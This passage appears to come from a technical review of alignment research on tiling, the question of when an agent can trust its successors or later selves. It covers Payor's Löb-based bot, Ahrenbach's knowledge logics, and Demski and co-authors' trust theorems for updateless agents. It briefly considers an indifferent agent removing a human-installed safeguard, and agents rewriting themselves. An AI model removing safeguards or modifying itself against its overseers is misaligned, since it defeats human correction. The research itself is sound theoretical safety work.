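2. For every Y, if the copy accepts Y, then □certified(Y). This is also plain from its code, because the copy accepts Y only when □certified(Y) holds.
3. So the copy is certified.

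T proves this in a few lines, so the bot accepts its copy without needing to know which successors the copy will accept. The bot now only has to establish that a proof about Y will exist, rather than that the proof would be correct, as the old definition required.

Payor suspects that the original design fails because it needs one proof of some fixed length to guarantee all future proofs, however long they are, though he doesn't claim to have fully explained this. He credits the idea of relying on future proofs to someone who suggested it 13 years earlier. Weaver's assistants in 2013 worked similarly, since Weaver let a machine act on the information that a proof existed.

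### What the parent never concludes

If the parent accepts a successor Y, it has proved that Y is certified, so it knows that Y will accept the chocolate. The parent knows only that T proves the same of any bot Z that Y might accept. It would need the soundness schema for T to conclude that Z will in fact accept the chocolate. For the generation after Z, it knows only that T proves that T proves it, and each further generation adds another "T proves". The parent never concludes that all its descendants will accept the chocolate.

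The builders can reach that conclusion because they trust T. The first bot accepts the chocolate. T proves that the first bot's successor is certified, so if T is sound, the successor is certified and also accepts the chocolate. The same argument applies to every later successor in any chain.

The parent's approval therefore depends on replacing "safe" with "provably safe" as its standard for successors. This works for chocolate because any failure happens at a particular step. It would not work for goals like the button that somebody has to press eventually, where Payor's method brings back the procrastination paradox. Suppose a bot counts as certified if it either presses the button or hands over to a bot that T proves certified. A bot that always hands over to a copy of itself is then certified exactly when T proves that it is. By Löb's theorem, T proves this, so the bot is certified even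 though nobody ever presses the button.

Payor uses Löb's theorem to prove that the new bot accepts the original design and every successor that design would have accepted. But the new bot rejects some harmless bots, such as one that accepts Y when T proves that T proves that Y is certified. If T is sound, that bot accepts the same successors as the new bot. For the new bot to approve it, however, T would have to prove that "Y is certified" is provable whenever it is provably provable, and Löb's theorem rules this out for a bot Y that refuses chocolate. Payor calls his method brittle for this reason. He thinks it can be adapted to the standard tiling problems he has seen, but would prefer a general theory that tracked proof lengths or levels of self-trust, perhaps learning from parametric polymorphism.

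One commenter objected that an equation like the one defining "certified" typically has infinitely many solutions, so an agent would trust exact copies of itself but not variants built on a different solution. The commenter later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

Another asked whether it would be enough to prove a small chance of failure that shrank with each generation. If the chance were at most 1 per cent for the first successor and halved with each one after, the total risk over an endless line would be below 2 per cent. Payor agreed that realistic settings may call for probabilities, but asked why anyone should trust the probabilities themselves on questions of safety. The best answer he knew was logical induction, whose guarantees still allow any finite number of bad probabilities. He expected that whatever works with probabilities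 could also work in logic, once researchers found some missing pieces.

### Weakening knowledge and belief

Payor left the logic alone and changed the agent's test. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Seth Ahrenbach changes the logic instead. He starts from the standard logics of knowledge and belief, in which Kφ means that the agent knows φ and Bφ that it believes φ. They combine some of these axioms:

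- Truth: if the agent knows φ, then φ is true.
- Positive introspection: if the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ. The version for belief is similar.
- Negative introspection: if the agent doesn't know φ, it knows that it doesn't. Again there is a version for belief.
- Belief consistency: the agent never believes both φ and its negation.

In these logics, the agent can also combine what it knows or believes, and by the rule of necessitation it knows (or believes) every theorem of the logic.

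Ahrenbach finds four well-known systems that become inconsistent if they allow self-referential sentences. S5, the most common logic of knowledge, has the axioms of truth and negative introspection, which together imply positive introspection. S4, which Jaakko Hintikka used for knowledge, has the axioms of truth and positive introspection. In both, Löb's theorem applies to the knowledge operator K. The truth axiom gives Kφ → φ for every φ, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every φ, including contradictions.

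KD45, the standard logic of belief, fails even though it has no truth axiom. It requires beliefs to be consistent, so the agent never believes a contradiction. The statement "if the agent believes a contradiction, the contradiction is true" therefore holds trivially, because its condition is never met. By Löb's theorem, the agent then believes the contradiction, which violates the consistency requirement. The fourth system, by Kraus and Lehmann, combines knowledge and belief, and both parts fail.

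Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop both positive and negative introspection, since keeping negative introspection would bring positive introspection back. He keeps truth, belief consistency, necessitation and the axiom that the agent believes whatever it knows. Each of his two logics replaces introspection with a weaker axiom. Under Reasonable Belief, an agent that believes φ does not also believe that it fails to know φ. Under Supported Belief, the weaker of the two, an agent that believes φ does not *know* that it fails to know φ. Agents using these logics can no longer infer "I know that I know φ" from "I know φ", or "I believe that I believe φ" from "I believe φ".

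This blocks the derivation of Löb's theorem, but the logics are still unsafe for reflective agents because truth and necessitation are enough to cause a contradiction. The contradiction arises from a sentence D, defined as "the agent does not know D".

1. If the agent knew D, then D would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know D.
2. That is exactly what D means, so the logic has proved D.
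3. By necessitation, the agent knows D, which contradicts line 1.

Philosophers call this the knower paradox, and David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a version of it in 1960. It doesn't use introspection, so it applies to both of Ahrenbach's logics. He argues that they are safe using small models of possible worlds in which Löb's theorem fails, but those models contain no self-referential sentences, and without such sentences the theorem doesn't follow in S4 or KD45 either. The argument from D does not affect belief on its own, since beliefs may be false, but a logic in which knowledge is contradictory is useless to a reflective agent.

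Ahrenbach considers giving up the truth axiom instead, but says this would go against the whole history of Western philosophy and would need a robust defence. Provability logic omits this axiom, which lets Critch's 2016 agents use Löb's theorem to cooperate without contradiction.

### How much smarter a successor could be

Payor's lemma places few limits on how clever the agents are. In Critch's group, one agent can use a much stronger theory than the others, so a successor could too. But the lemma only helps with outcomes the agents can bring about by deciding to. A line of agents can make "we all cooperate" true this way, but no amount of trust among them can make 1 and 7 the right numbers for the two registers. The lemma could therefore support a parent's trust that its successor will keep to an agreed policy, but not trust in the successor's judgement about which actions are safe. The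 policy also has to specify the action in advance, whereas the Vingean principle concerns choices the parent can't foresee.

As with Christiano's system, the drawback of using probabilities is that no program could compute ones that obey all four of Demski's rules. A successor also could not improve on its parent by thinking for longer, because the parent would already be certain of every theorem.

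Payor's bot can accept a successor that finds proofs faster, or finds proofs its parent would never have found, but not one that relies on a stronger theory. Suppose the successor uses T+1, which is T plus the soundness schema for T, and accepts any bot that T+1 proves certified. The parent would have to show that T also proves each of these bots certified. For a bot that refuses chocolate, T would have to prove that if T is consistent, so is T+1. But T+1 proves that T is consistent, so T+1 would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem it cannot do if it is consistent. The theorem prover Milawa has the same limit.

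Ahrenbach's logics contain no actions or successors, so they don't settle how clever a successor may be. Even without the knower paradox, they would not suit an agent whose knowledge consists of proofs. For such an agent, positive introspection is the step from □φ to □□φ. That step is a fact about arithmetic, so choosing different axioms cannot remove it.

Of these proposals, only Payor's bot approves an endless line of successors without its theory growing weaker, even though it can't predict their choices. It does so by requiring less than the 2013 agents did, and people who trust T still have to provide the assurance that the bot's distant descendants are safe.

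## Trust theorems for agents that maximize expected utility, 2024 and 2025

Payor's bot only has to accept or reject a successor, but an agent that maximises expected utility has to compare options. *Understanding Trust* contains tiling theorems for such agents. Demski drafted the paper in 2024 for ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, and completed it in March 2025 with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport. Both had joined his AI Safety Camp project that spring, according to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026). The three call their results "mathematical sketches". As far as they knew, nobody had published a tiling theorem for updateless decision theory (UDT), although UDT's main attraction is that an agent using it should have no reason to change.

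### What counts as trust

Under their definition, an agent at the moment of one decision trusts an agent at the moment of another if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify that agent. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are possible. A robot might not want to change the route it will choose tomorrow, but might want to change the speed. A set of properties tiles if an agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later ones, at least with respect to modifications that could remove those properties.

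The two moments can also belong to different agents, so Demski has four uses in mind:

- AI to AI: an AI system keeps its safety properties when it could modify itself or its successors.
- Agent to agent: tiling serves as a test of rationality. A decision theory that recommends switching to another decision theory is in a sense inconsistent.
- Human to AI: people work out when they can justifiably trust an AI system's decisions, which is a version of the alignment problem.
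- AI to human: an AI system leaves people free to make their own decisions, including a decision to shut it down, and does not manipulate them.

In the formal model, each observation has its own set of available actions, and a policy assigns one action to each observation. An observation includes the agent's memories. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to respond to certain other observations in certain ways. Each self-modifying action has a harmless look-alike that an observer could not tell apart from it. For example, if a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to do so.

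A policy's effective policy describes what the agent ends up doing. One finds it by replacing each self-modifying action with its look-alike and writing in the responses that action would have forced, until no self-modifying actions remain. If a robot's policy is to rewire itself on Monday so that it takes a tunnel on Tuesday instead of a bridge, its effective policy is to pretend to rewire itself on Monday and take the tunnel on Tuesday. Demski and his co-authors exclude decision problems in which the replacements never end or their order affects the result, and they assume that every modification works with certainty.

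### Two versions of updateless decision theory

A UDT agent acts as it would have committed to act in advance, and counterfactual mugging shows why this matters for tiling. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $45, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that agents using either of the two most common decision theories would see the value of agreeing beforehand but refuse to pay once the coin had landed heads. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite its later self so that it pays, as a UDT agent would without being rewritten.

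Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. His original version, now called UDT 1.0, picks single actions. When it observes o, it chooses the action a that maximises

E(u | π(o) = a),

where u is utility and π is the agent's own policy. This is the utility the agent expects if it responds to o with a. The agent calculates it from its prior, the beliefs it held before observing anything. Dai did not explain how an agent should form beliefs about calculations it has not done. He assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply them, and described the question as an open problem.

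Dai later noticed that UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and his co-authors illustrate this with a game in which an agent presses either a red button or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to choose again. The agent earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

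Suppose the agent assigns probability q to pressing green on the other turn, whichever button it presses now. Pressing green is then worth 10q dollars and pressing red 5(1 − q), so the agent presses red if q is below 1/3. If q is below 1/3 on both turns, the agent presses red twice and earns $5 instead of $10. If nobody told the agent which turn it was, it would observe the same thing on both turns and respond the same way. It would then compare $10 for pressing green twice with $5 for pressing red twice, and press green.

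UDT 1.1, Dai's 2010 correction, chooses a whole policy ρ to maximise E(u | π = ρ). In the button problem, pressing green twice earns $10, pressing red twice earns $5, and the two mixed policies earn nothing, so an agent using UDT 1.1 presses green on both turns.

In the same problem, an agent that uses UDT 1.0 can come to distrust itself. With q = 0.2, pressing red on the first turn is worth $4 and pressing green is worth $2. If the agent could press green and also force itself to press green on the second turn, it would expect $10, so it would prefer to modify itself.

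### Two theorems with short proofs

Like Diffractor's 2018 attempt, these theorems need a fair environment. Demski and his co-authors first assume that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility, which they call Policy Fairness. An agent can lose utility for walking east, since it could walk another way, but not for being written in C++ or for how it reaches its decisions.

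Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy (Theorem 1). The proof compares an arbitrary self-modifying policy ρ with its effective policy eff(ρ). Since eff(ρ) contains no self-modifying actions, it is its own effective policy. So ρ and eff(ρ) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative without self-modification.

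The paper calls this theorem unsatisfying because it involves nothing like one agent trusting another. UDT 1.1 settles every response in a single calculation. McAllister (2011) points out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that an algorithm that has found the best policy needs no more expected-utility calculations as long as it remembers the result. The later self only looks up an answer that the earlier self already had, so the theorem does not respect the Vingean principle.

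Earlier theorems about self-modification have much the same limitation. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent following an optimal policy will not modify itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves a related theorem under an assumption similar to Policy Fairness, that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on its modifications. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), one condition for that result is that the agent can predict how a modification will affect its future policy.

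UDT 1.0 looks more promising because it makes each choice separately, while still uncertain about the others. But the button problem shows that a theorem about UDT 1.0 has to rule out failures of coordination. Theorem 2 does this with an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must rate that policy's action at every observation at least as highly as the action it actually takes. The agent with q = 0.2 violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but on each turn the agent rates pressing green below pressing red.

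If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold, an agent using UDT 1.0 never finds a self-modifying action strictly better than all its other options. Suppose it did at some observation. By Policy Fairness, the agent's effective policy is as good overall as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's action at that observation must then look at least as good as the self-modifying one. Effective policies contain no self-modifying actions, so the agent had another option at least as good, which contradicts the supposition.

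Demski and his co-authors complain that this comes close to assuming what they wanted to prove. The agent trusts itself because they assume that it never falls into a coordination trap, and they call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". The agent does not reason about how its later self will decide.

### Five assumptions for a Vingean theorem

Theorem 3 replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions about what the agent knows of its own decision procedure. It depends on the difference between naming an action ("I will take the tunnel") and describing it ("I will take whichever route has the higher expected utility"). An agent that has not done the calculation may not know which route fits the description.

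Suppose the agent observes o and is considering a self-modifying action m, which would force it to respond to another observation, o′, with the action f. Let m̂ be the harmless look-alike of m. The theorem has five assumptions.

- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying action forces exactly one response. That response is to a different observation and is not itself self-modifying.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: doing m is worth exactly as much as doing m̂ on the supposition that the agent would respond to o′ with f anyway.
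- Faith in Joint Argmax: consider all pairs made up of an action at o that is not self-modifying and an action at o′. Let J be a description, "the o′ half of the best pair". If the agent supposes that it will respond to o′ with J, its best action at o must look worth at least as much as the best pair does when both of its actions are named. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that maximises a quantity.)
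- Action Coordination: let D be another description, "the action at o′ with the highest expected utility considered on its own". The agent is certain that D and J are the same action.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will respond to o′ with D. It knows that its later self will use UDT 1.0, though it need not know which action that will produce.

The conclusion is again that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. In the proof, a is any non-self-modifying action at o, and b is any action at o′.

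1. E(u | π(o) = m) = E(u | π(o) = m̂ and π(o′) = f), by Fine-Grained Fairness. Limited Self-Modification guarantees that f is the only response m changes.
2. This is at most the maximum over a of E(u | π(o) = a and π(o′) = f), because m̂ is one of the actions that a can stand for.
3. This is at most the maximum over a and b of E(u | π(o) = a and π(o′) = b), because f is one of the actions that b can stand for.
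4. This is at most the maximum over a of E(u | π(o) = a and π(o′) = J), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. This equals the maximum over a of E(u | π(o) = a and π(o′) = D), by Action Coordination.
6. This equals the maximum over a of E(u | π(o) = a), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is already certain that it will respond to o′ with D, so supposing it adds nothing.

The result of line 6 is the value of the agent's best non-self-modifying action, so m cannot be worth more. The argument first requires trust at line 4, where the agent stops comparing named responses to o′ and begins to rely on whatever its later self will choose.

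An appendix contains Theorem 4, an earlier variation that the authors consider inferior. Its version of Action Coordination requires that learning one named response never changes which action looks best at another observation. The button problem always violates this, because an agent that learned it had pressed red on the other turn would want to press red now. Theorem 3 requires only that the button that looks best on its own belong to the best pair, which is true for an agent that gives green a probability above 1/3 on the other turn.

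### A robot with a soldering iron

We can test Theorem 3 by assigning made-up utilities to the robot's choice between a bridge and a tunnel. On Monday the robot can wait, rewire itself so that it will take one particular route on Tuesday, or pretend to rewire itself. Rewiring, real or pretended, lowers utility by 1 unit. The tunnel is the better route, but the robot has not yet worked out which route is better according to its own beliefs.

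| On Monday | Tunnel on Tuesday | Bridge on Tuesday | Own choice on Tuesday, Faith holds | Own choice on Tuesday, Faith fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Pretend to rewire | 9 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

In the first case, the robot values "wait, then take whichever route I choose" at 10, as in the column where Faith holds. It could also rewire itself to take the bridge.

- Rewiring for the bridge is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then taking the bridge, which is 5 (line 1).
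- Waiting and then taking the bridge is worth 6 (line 2).
- Waiting and then taking the tunnel, the best named pair, is worth 10 (line 3).
- Waiting and then taking the route from the best pair, described but not named, is worth 10 (line 4).
- The robot is certain that this is also the route that looks best on its own, and that it will take that route. Waiting is therefore worth 10 (lines 5 and 6).

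So rewiring for the bridge is worth 5, rewiring for the tunnel is worth 9, and waiting is worth 10. The robot therefore does not rewire itself.

Now suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that its calculation on Tuesday will favour the tunnel or the bridge. The named pairs keep their values, but waiting is now worth the average of 10 and 6, which is 8. Line 4 fails because 10 is more than 8. Rewiring for the tunnel is still worth 9, so the robot rewires itself. It still believes that it will use UDT 1.0 on Tuesday, but it no longer expects UDT 1.0 to do as well as a named route it could fix today.

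### Knowing the value of a choice before making it

Demski and his co-authors regard Faith in Joint Argmax as a serious weakness. The agent need not know which action it will take, but it must either know exactly how good that action will be or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

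If the robot's expectations follow the ordinary rules of probability, the value of waiting is a weighted average of 10 and 6, which reaches 10 only if the robot is certain that it will take the tunnel. The same holds for any agent that satisfies the other assumptions. Such an agent is certain that it will respond to o′ with J, so line 4 compares the value of its best action at o with the value of the best named pair. The value of the best action at o is an average over the responses to o′ that the agent thinks possible, and it can equal the maximum only if every one of those responses reaches the maximum. An agent with ordinary probabilities must therefore either know what it will do or consider everything it might do equally good.

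If the agent knows what it will do, the theorem is not Vingean. An agent that is certain that it will take the tunnel also has no well-defined expectation for taking the bridge. The problem of the $5 and $10 bills arose from a similar technical difficulty.

An agent can trust a choice it cannot predict if everything it might do looks equally good to it. A strong chess player may expect to win with whichever move she settles on, because she would settle only on a move she had found good. If she supposes that she will play a certain move, that is evidence that the move is good. But under Fine-Grained Fairness, a move she forces herself to play in advance is worth as much as the same move chosen after thinking. So she would be indifferent between thinking and committing to a move picked blindly, provided that committing had no downside of its own. Under Theorem 3 this counts as trust, because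 she does not strictly prefer to commit.

Approximate trust is still possible despite these difficulties. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most δ, the chain of inequalities still holds with δ added from line 4 onward. No modification can then look better than the best alternative by more than δ, so an agent will leave itself alone if the act of modifying itself loses more than δ in utility. If the robot assigns probability q to choosing the bridge, waiting is worth 10 − 4q. The utility lost by soldering is then enough to deter it from rewiring when q is below 1/4.

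The assumption also allows overestimates, so it does not distinguish justified trust from misplaced trust. An agent that is wrongly certain it will press a button tomorrow may see no reason to modify itself today, even if it keeps putting the task off. Theorem 3 describes what the agent prefers given its own beliefs, which may be wrong.

### Why Löb's theorem does not arise

Löb's theorem stopped a proof-based parent from concluding that whatever its child proved was true. The agent in Theorem 3 does not need that conclusion. It knows that its later self will take the action with the highest expected utility, and it needs an expectation about the result. Armstrong had already observed that Löb's theorem fails when high probability replaces proof, and Demski and his co-authors took this as a sign that much simpler tiling results might be possible.

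The agent still has to infer "this action will turn out well" from "my later self will judge this action best". Faith in Joint Argmax justifies that inference, so its role is much like that of the soundness schema. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot contain its own soundness schema, but an agent can satisfy Faith in Joint Argmax without contradiction, for example if all its options are equally good. The remaining problem is to find a realistic agent that satisfies it and can still gain from thinking.

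Part of the difficulty is that the assumptions involve the agent's expectations about the outcome of a calculation that uses its own expectations. This kind of self-reference can lead to paradoxes. Demski and his co-authors suggest redoing the proof within a 2013 system by Christiano and his colleagues that has nearly exact beliefs about its own probabilities. They acknowledge that the result would still be somewhat unrealistic, because nobody could compute such a system. For a realistic theorem they look to agents with computational uncertainty, and they offer preliminary proposals that start from logical induction.

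Diffractor's maximiser also had to place full value on "whatever I choose", but it compared itself with rival programs whose choices it could work out. The agent in Theorem 3 considers only modifications that force one specific response, and it must estimate the value of that response in advance to evaluate the modification. If it can force any response to o′, it must estimate the value of every response, which is most of the work it might have left to its later self.

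### Keeping oneself and improving oneself

The authors call the restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe". A real program would edit its source code, and even a small edit could change its responses to countless observations. They expect that a better theorem could relax Limited Self-Modification considerably, though perhaps not remove it for agents that learn from experience. If a modification changes an agent forever, the agent will never have seen all the consequences.

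*Communication & Trust*, Demski's follow-up paper for ILIAD 2025, relaxes the assumption that modifications are a separate class of actions that always work. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, every action in the new paper has some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to how a physical machine works, since it can damage itself by accident. Demski describes the paper as an incremental improvement.

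All three theorems show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might still do it. *Model-based Utility Functions* discusses the same point in connection with Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which switches to new software only for a strict improvement, because switching without a gain would be wasted effort. A rule that breaks ties in favour of staying the same would prevent indifferent agents from modifying themselves, as would a small utility penalty for modification. Without either, an agent could remove a safeguard whenever it expected the removal to make no difference to its utility, even if people had installed the safeguard in case the agent's expectations were wrong.

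A more basic limitation is that an agent can decline to modify itself without being able to recognise a better successor. The theorems compare an agent's later choice with responses that the agent could name now. They do not cover an action such as "hand control to a program that reasons better than I do", since no list of named responses describes what such a program would do. Knowledge of Decision Procedure would not help either, because it lets the agent rely on a later self that applies UDT 1.0 to the same prior and utility function, and a better reasoner might have different beliefs. An agent that satisfies Faith in Joint Argmax already expects its later choice to be at least as good as any response it could name, so it sees nothing to improve in its decision procedure.

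Theorem 3 meets some requirements that the proof-based work did not. The agent can pursue goals that can be met to different degrees, instead of accepting any option that passes a test, and it doesn't rely on a theory that weakens from one moment to the next. Of the four intended uses, the theorem is most directly relevant to the AI-to-AI one, in the special case where a system considers changing its later self. It also supports UDT 1.0 as a candidate in the agent-to-agent case, at least for problems without coordination traps.

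This work offers much less to people deciding whether to trust an AI system, whose beliefs, values and way of making decisions may all differ from theirs. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that he could imagine researchers entirely solving tiling for logically uncertain agents without learning much about trust between humans and AI. He expected such work to apply mainly to AIs whose values are completely fixed. His more recent project at the research training programme MATS directly addresses the human-to-AI case. According to *Abram Demski*, published by MATS, the project uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, and asks when one should trust the other.

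## Extending the theorems to agents with limited computing power, 2025 and 2026

An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy that is best according to its prior, however much it learns later. This is reasonable if the agent has worked out everything its prior implies. But a machine with limited computing power starts with beliefs it has hardly thought about, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything.

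Suppose that in counterfactual mugging the predictor uses the 87,653rd digit of π instead of a coin. It asks the agent for $10 if the digit is even, and pays $100 if the digit is odd, provided the agent would have handed over the $10. On its first day an inductor might give "the digit is even" a probability of 0.99 for no good reason. Being willing to pay then seems worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 10 = −$8.90, so the agent commits to refusing.

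With a little more thought, the agent would see that it cannot predict the digit and would give each possibility a probability of 0.5. Being willing to pay is then worth $45. But if it keeps thinking until it calculates that the digit is even, it again sees no reason to pay. The agent needs to base its commitment on some of its thinking and disregard the rest, but UDT has no rule for how much to use.

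### Counterfactual mugging with evidence

Demski and his co-authors study this problem using a case where the extra information comes from observation. The predictor has a coin of unknown bias, and the agent considers every bias equally likely. The predictor tosses the coin several times as a demonstration and then makes the toss that counts. If that toss lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor may pay the agent $100. The best policy depends on how the predictor works out what the agent would have done.

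Suppose it considers only what the agent would have done after the demonstration it actually saw. Let p be the probability of heads given that demonstration. An agent that is willing to pay loses $10 with probability p and gains $100 with probability 1 − p, so it should be willing if

100(1 − p) > 10p,

which means that p must be below 10/11.

If the demonstration consists of n tosses that all land heads, p is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five heads, p is 6/7, and the agent should pay. After nine heads, p is 10/11, and paying and refusing are equally good. After ten heads, p is 11/12, and being willing to pay is worth −$0.83, so the agent should refuse. The agent has used the demonstration as an ordinary Bayesian would, though it still ignores the result of the toss that counts.

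Now suppose that the predictor considers every demonstration the agent might have seen. If the final toss lands tails, the predictor pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of handing over $10 when that toss lands heads. Let s be the chance of a demonstration of ten heads, given that the final toss lands heads. Before the demonstration, the final toss is equally likely to land either way. A policy of paying after ten heads therefore costs $10 with probability s/2, or 5s dollars on average. It also raises the chance of receiving the $100 by s when the final toss lands tails, which is worth 50s dollars on average. The same calculation holds for any other demonstration, so the agent should always pay.

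The agent has the same prior and the same evidence in both cases, but only in the first should it act on the evidence. Demski and his co-authors explain the difference by splitting expected utility into branches, one for each possible observation o:

E(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o).

Here φ is the statement that the agent would respond to a particular observation in a certain way. If φ has almost no effect on the probabilities of the branches or on the utility in any other branch, the agent can choose its response by considering only its own branch. It then acts as if it had updated on the observation. When the predictor considers every demonstration, paying after ten heads also earns the agent money after ten tails. The agent should not update in this case, because its choice in one branch affects its utility in another.

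UDT therefore "behaves updatefully unless it thinks it has a good reason not to", as the three authors put it. They want the same to hold for what an agent learns by thinking, because better information could then make up for a bad prior. However, the agent uses that same prior to judge whether the branches are connected. An inductor's early beliefs could include a baseless connection between the digit of π and some unrelated reward, and the agent would act on it. The authors need further conditions to exclude such beliefs. They say it is not yet clear how to get a result like this for agents with computational uncertainty.

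### When thinking counts as an observation

Demski and his co-authors apply the branch calculation to thinking by treating the agent's complete list of beliefs as its observation. A policy then assigns an action to each complete list the agent might have. They use beliefs because these can change overnight even when nothing new has happened in the world. A list of the facts the agent knows would not capture the change, since part of its knowledge consists of inferences it has made only roughly or partway.

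On any given day, a logical inductor assigns meaningful probabilities to only finitely many sentences. A sentence that states all of those probabilities is far longer than any of the sentences they apply to, so the inductor has no meaningful probability for it. UDT needs the probability of each possible observation, but the observations here are sentences of this kind, so the probabilities it needs are missing.

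Sam Eisenstat proposed a remedy, Bayesian logical induction, in unpublished work that the paper describes in an appendix. A sentence is small on a given day if the inductor gives it a real price that day, and large otherwise. Changing the prices of large sentences does not affect whether the market is a logical inductor, so Eisenstat is free to choose those prices.

1. Start with an inductor whose prices obey the basic laws of probability every day. A tautology costs 1, for example, and if two sentences exclude each other, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices.
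2. For each possible price list L, write out the large sentence "tomorrow's list is L". Round the prices so that there are only finitely many lists, and make the rounding finer as the days go on.
3. Leave the prices of small sentences as they are, apart from the rounding.
4. Supposing that the list on some later day is L, give each sentence the price that L gives it. If one supposes lists for two later days, use the list for the later of them.
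5. Choose probabilities for tomorrow's possible lists so that today's price for every sentence equals its average price across those lists, weighted by their probabilities.
6. When tomorrow comes, the agent learns which list is the actual one and conditions on it.

Suppose φ has probability 0.5 today and will have probability either 0.8 or 0.3 on tomorrow's list. The weights on the two possible lists must then be 0.4 and 0.6, since 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the inductor's overnight computation gives 0.8, the agent has made an ordinary Bayesian update from 0.5 to 0.8 after observing which list came up. An agent using UDT can now treat the result of a computation like the result of a coin toss.

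The construction defines the probabilities UDT needs, but it takes too much computation for anyone to use it to calculate them. With only ten sentences and prices rounded to tenths, there could be 11¹⁰ lists, or about 26 billion, and the construction requires the number of small sentences to grow faster than any power of n.

Step 5 has at least one solution that isn't useful. The agent can give probability 1 to "tomorrow's list will be the same as today's". The averages then balance, but any change of mind has probability zero. An updateless agent would have no reason to plan for branches in which it had learned something, because it would give them no weight. Its small beliefs would probably contradict its certainty that the list will stay the same, because a logical inductor learns that its prices do change. Demski and his co-authors conclude that Eisenstat's conditions are incomplete.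 They also suggest a version without rounding, which replaces the sum with an integral over small neighbourhoods of price lists. The printed formula seems to lack a normalising factor, because its right-hand side shrinks to zero along with the neighbourhoods.

Besides having good probabilities for the lists, UDT must judge what would happen if it responded to a particular list with a particular action, and sentences about this are large too. Universal instantiation, the condition Soto proposed in 2023, would help by extending the agent's beliefs about all lists to each particular list. The authors add the condition that, for uncertain quantities A and B, the agent's expectation of A + B should equal its expectation of A plus its expectation of B.

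They conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 work for agents with computational uncertainty and lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, but they prove no theorem about such agents. They argue briefly that Bayesian logical induction still counts as logical induction, but do not specify how fast the rounding must improve.

Demski later described the choice of prior as a real drawback of UDT. In *coherent care* he argues that UDT defines the best procedure for each decision problem in a broad class, but not one procedure that is best for all of them, because the agent has to supply its own prior. For a machine that reasons about mathematics, this includes deciding which mathematical truths the prior should already contain. The most common rival theories avoid the question because their recommendations depend only on the agent's present beliefs. Demski thinks the drawback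 may be especially serious for trust between humans and AI systems, who may not even describe the world in the same terms. One remedy he mentions is to make the prior part of the agent's current state, so that the prior can change too.

### An anonymous attempt to remove omniscience

Theorem 3 of the 2025 paper assumes Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires an agent to value its later choice as highly as the best option it could name now. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace this assumption with something an agent could learn. The note has no named author, no date and no sign of review. It cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it was written later.

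The note starts with the approximate trust described in the last section, where a small error in valuing the later choice makes self-modification look better by at most that error. This part is correct because the error enters the proof at only one line.

The note then relaxes two other assumptions in a similar way. Theorem 3 assumes the agent is certain that it will use UDT 1.0 later and that the action that looks best on its own belongs to the best pair. If the agent is instead only 99 per cent sure of each, under every condition used in the proof, and utilities lie between 0 and 1, each doubt adds at most 0.02 to the error. This follows from a short lemma, which is also correct.

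A fixed error could still be large enough to make an agent rewrite itself, so the note's argument requires the error to shrink with experience. For this it uses the theory of bounded inductive rationality that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published in 2023. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and tests hypotheses that each recommend an option and promise a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to earn, the agent has to try it often enough to find out whether the promise is good. The note concludes that, under its assumptions, the average difference between the best available reward and what the agent earns approaches zero.

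The weak point is that the note uses the same symbol for two different quantities, this shortfall and the amount by which the agent undervalues its later choice. The robot from the last section valued waiting at only 8 on Monday, when it could not tell which route it would choose. On Tuesday it may do its calculation, take the tunnel and earn the full 10. Its shortfall is then zero, but on Monday it undervalued its choice by 2, which was enough to make it prefer rewiring itself.

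If the robot faced the same choice every week, it could learn from its record that waiting always earns 10. This argument might repair the proof, but it would have to show that the agent's estimate for "whatever I choose" follows that record. The note proves only that the agent's reward approaches the best available.

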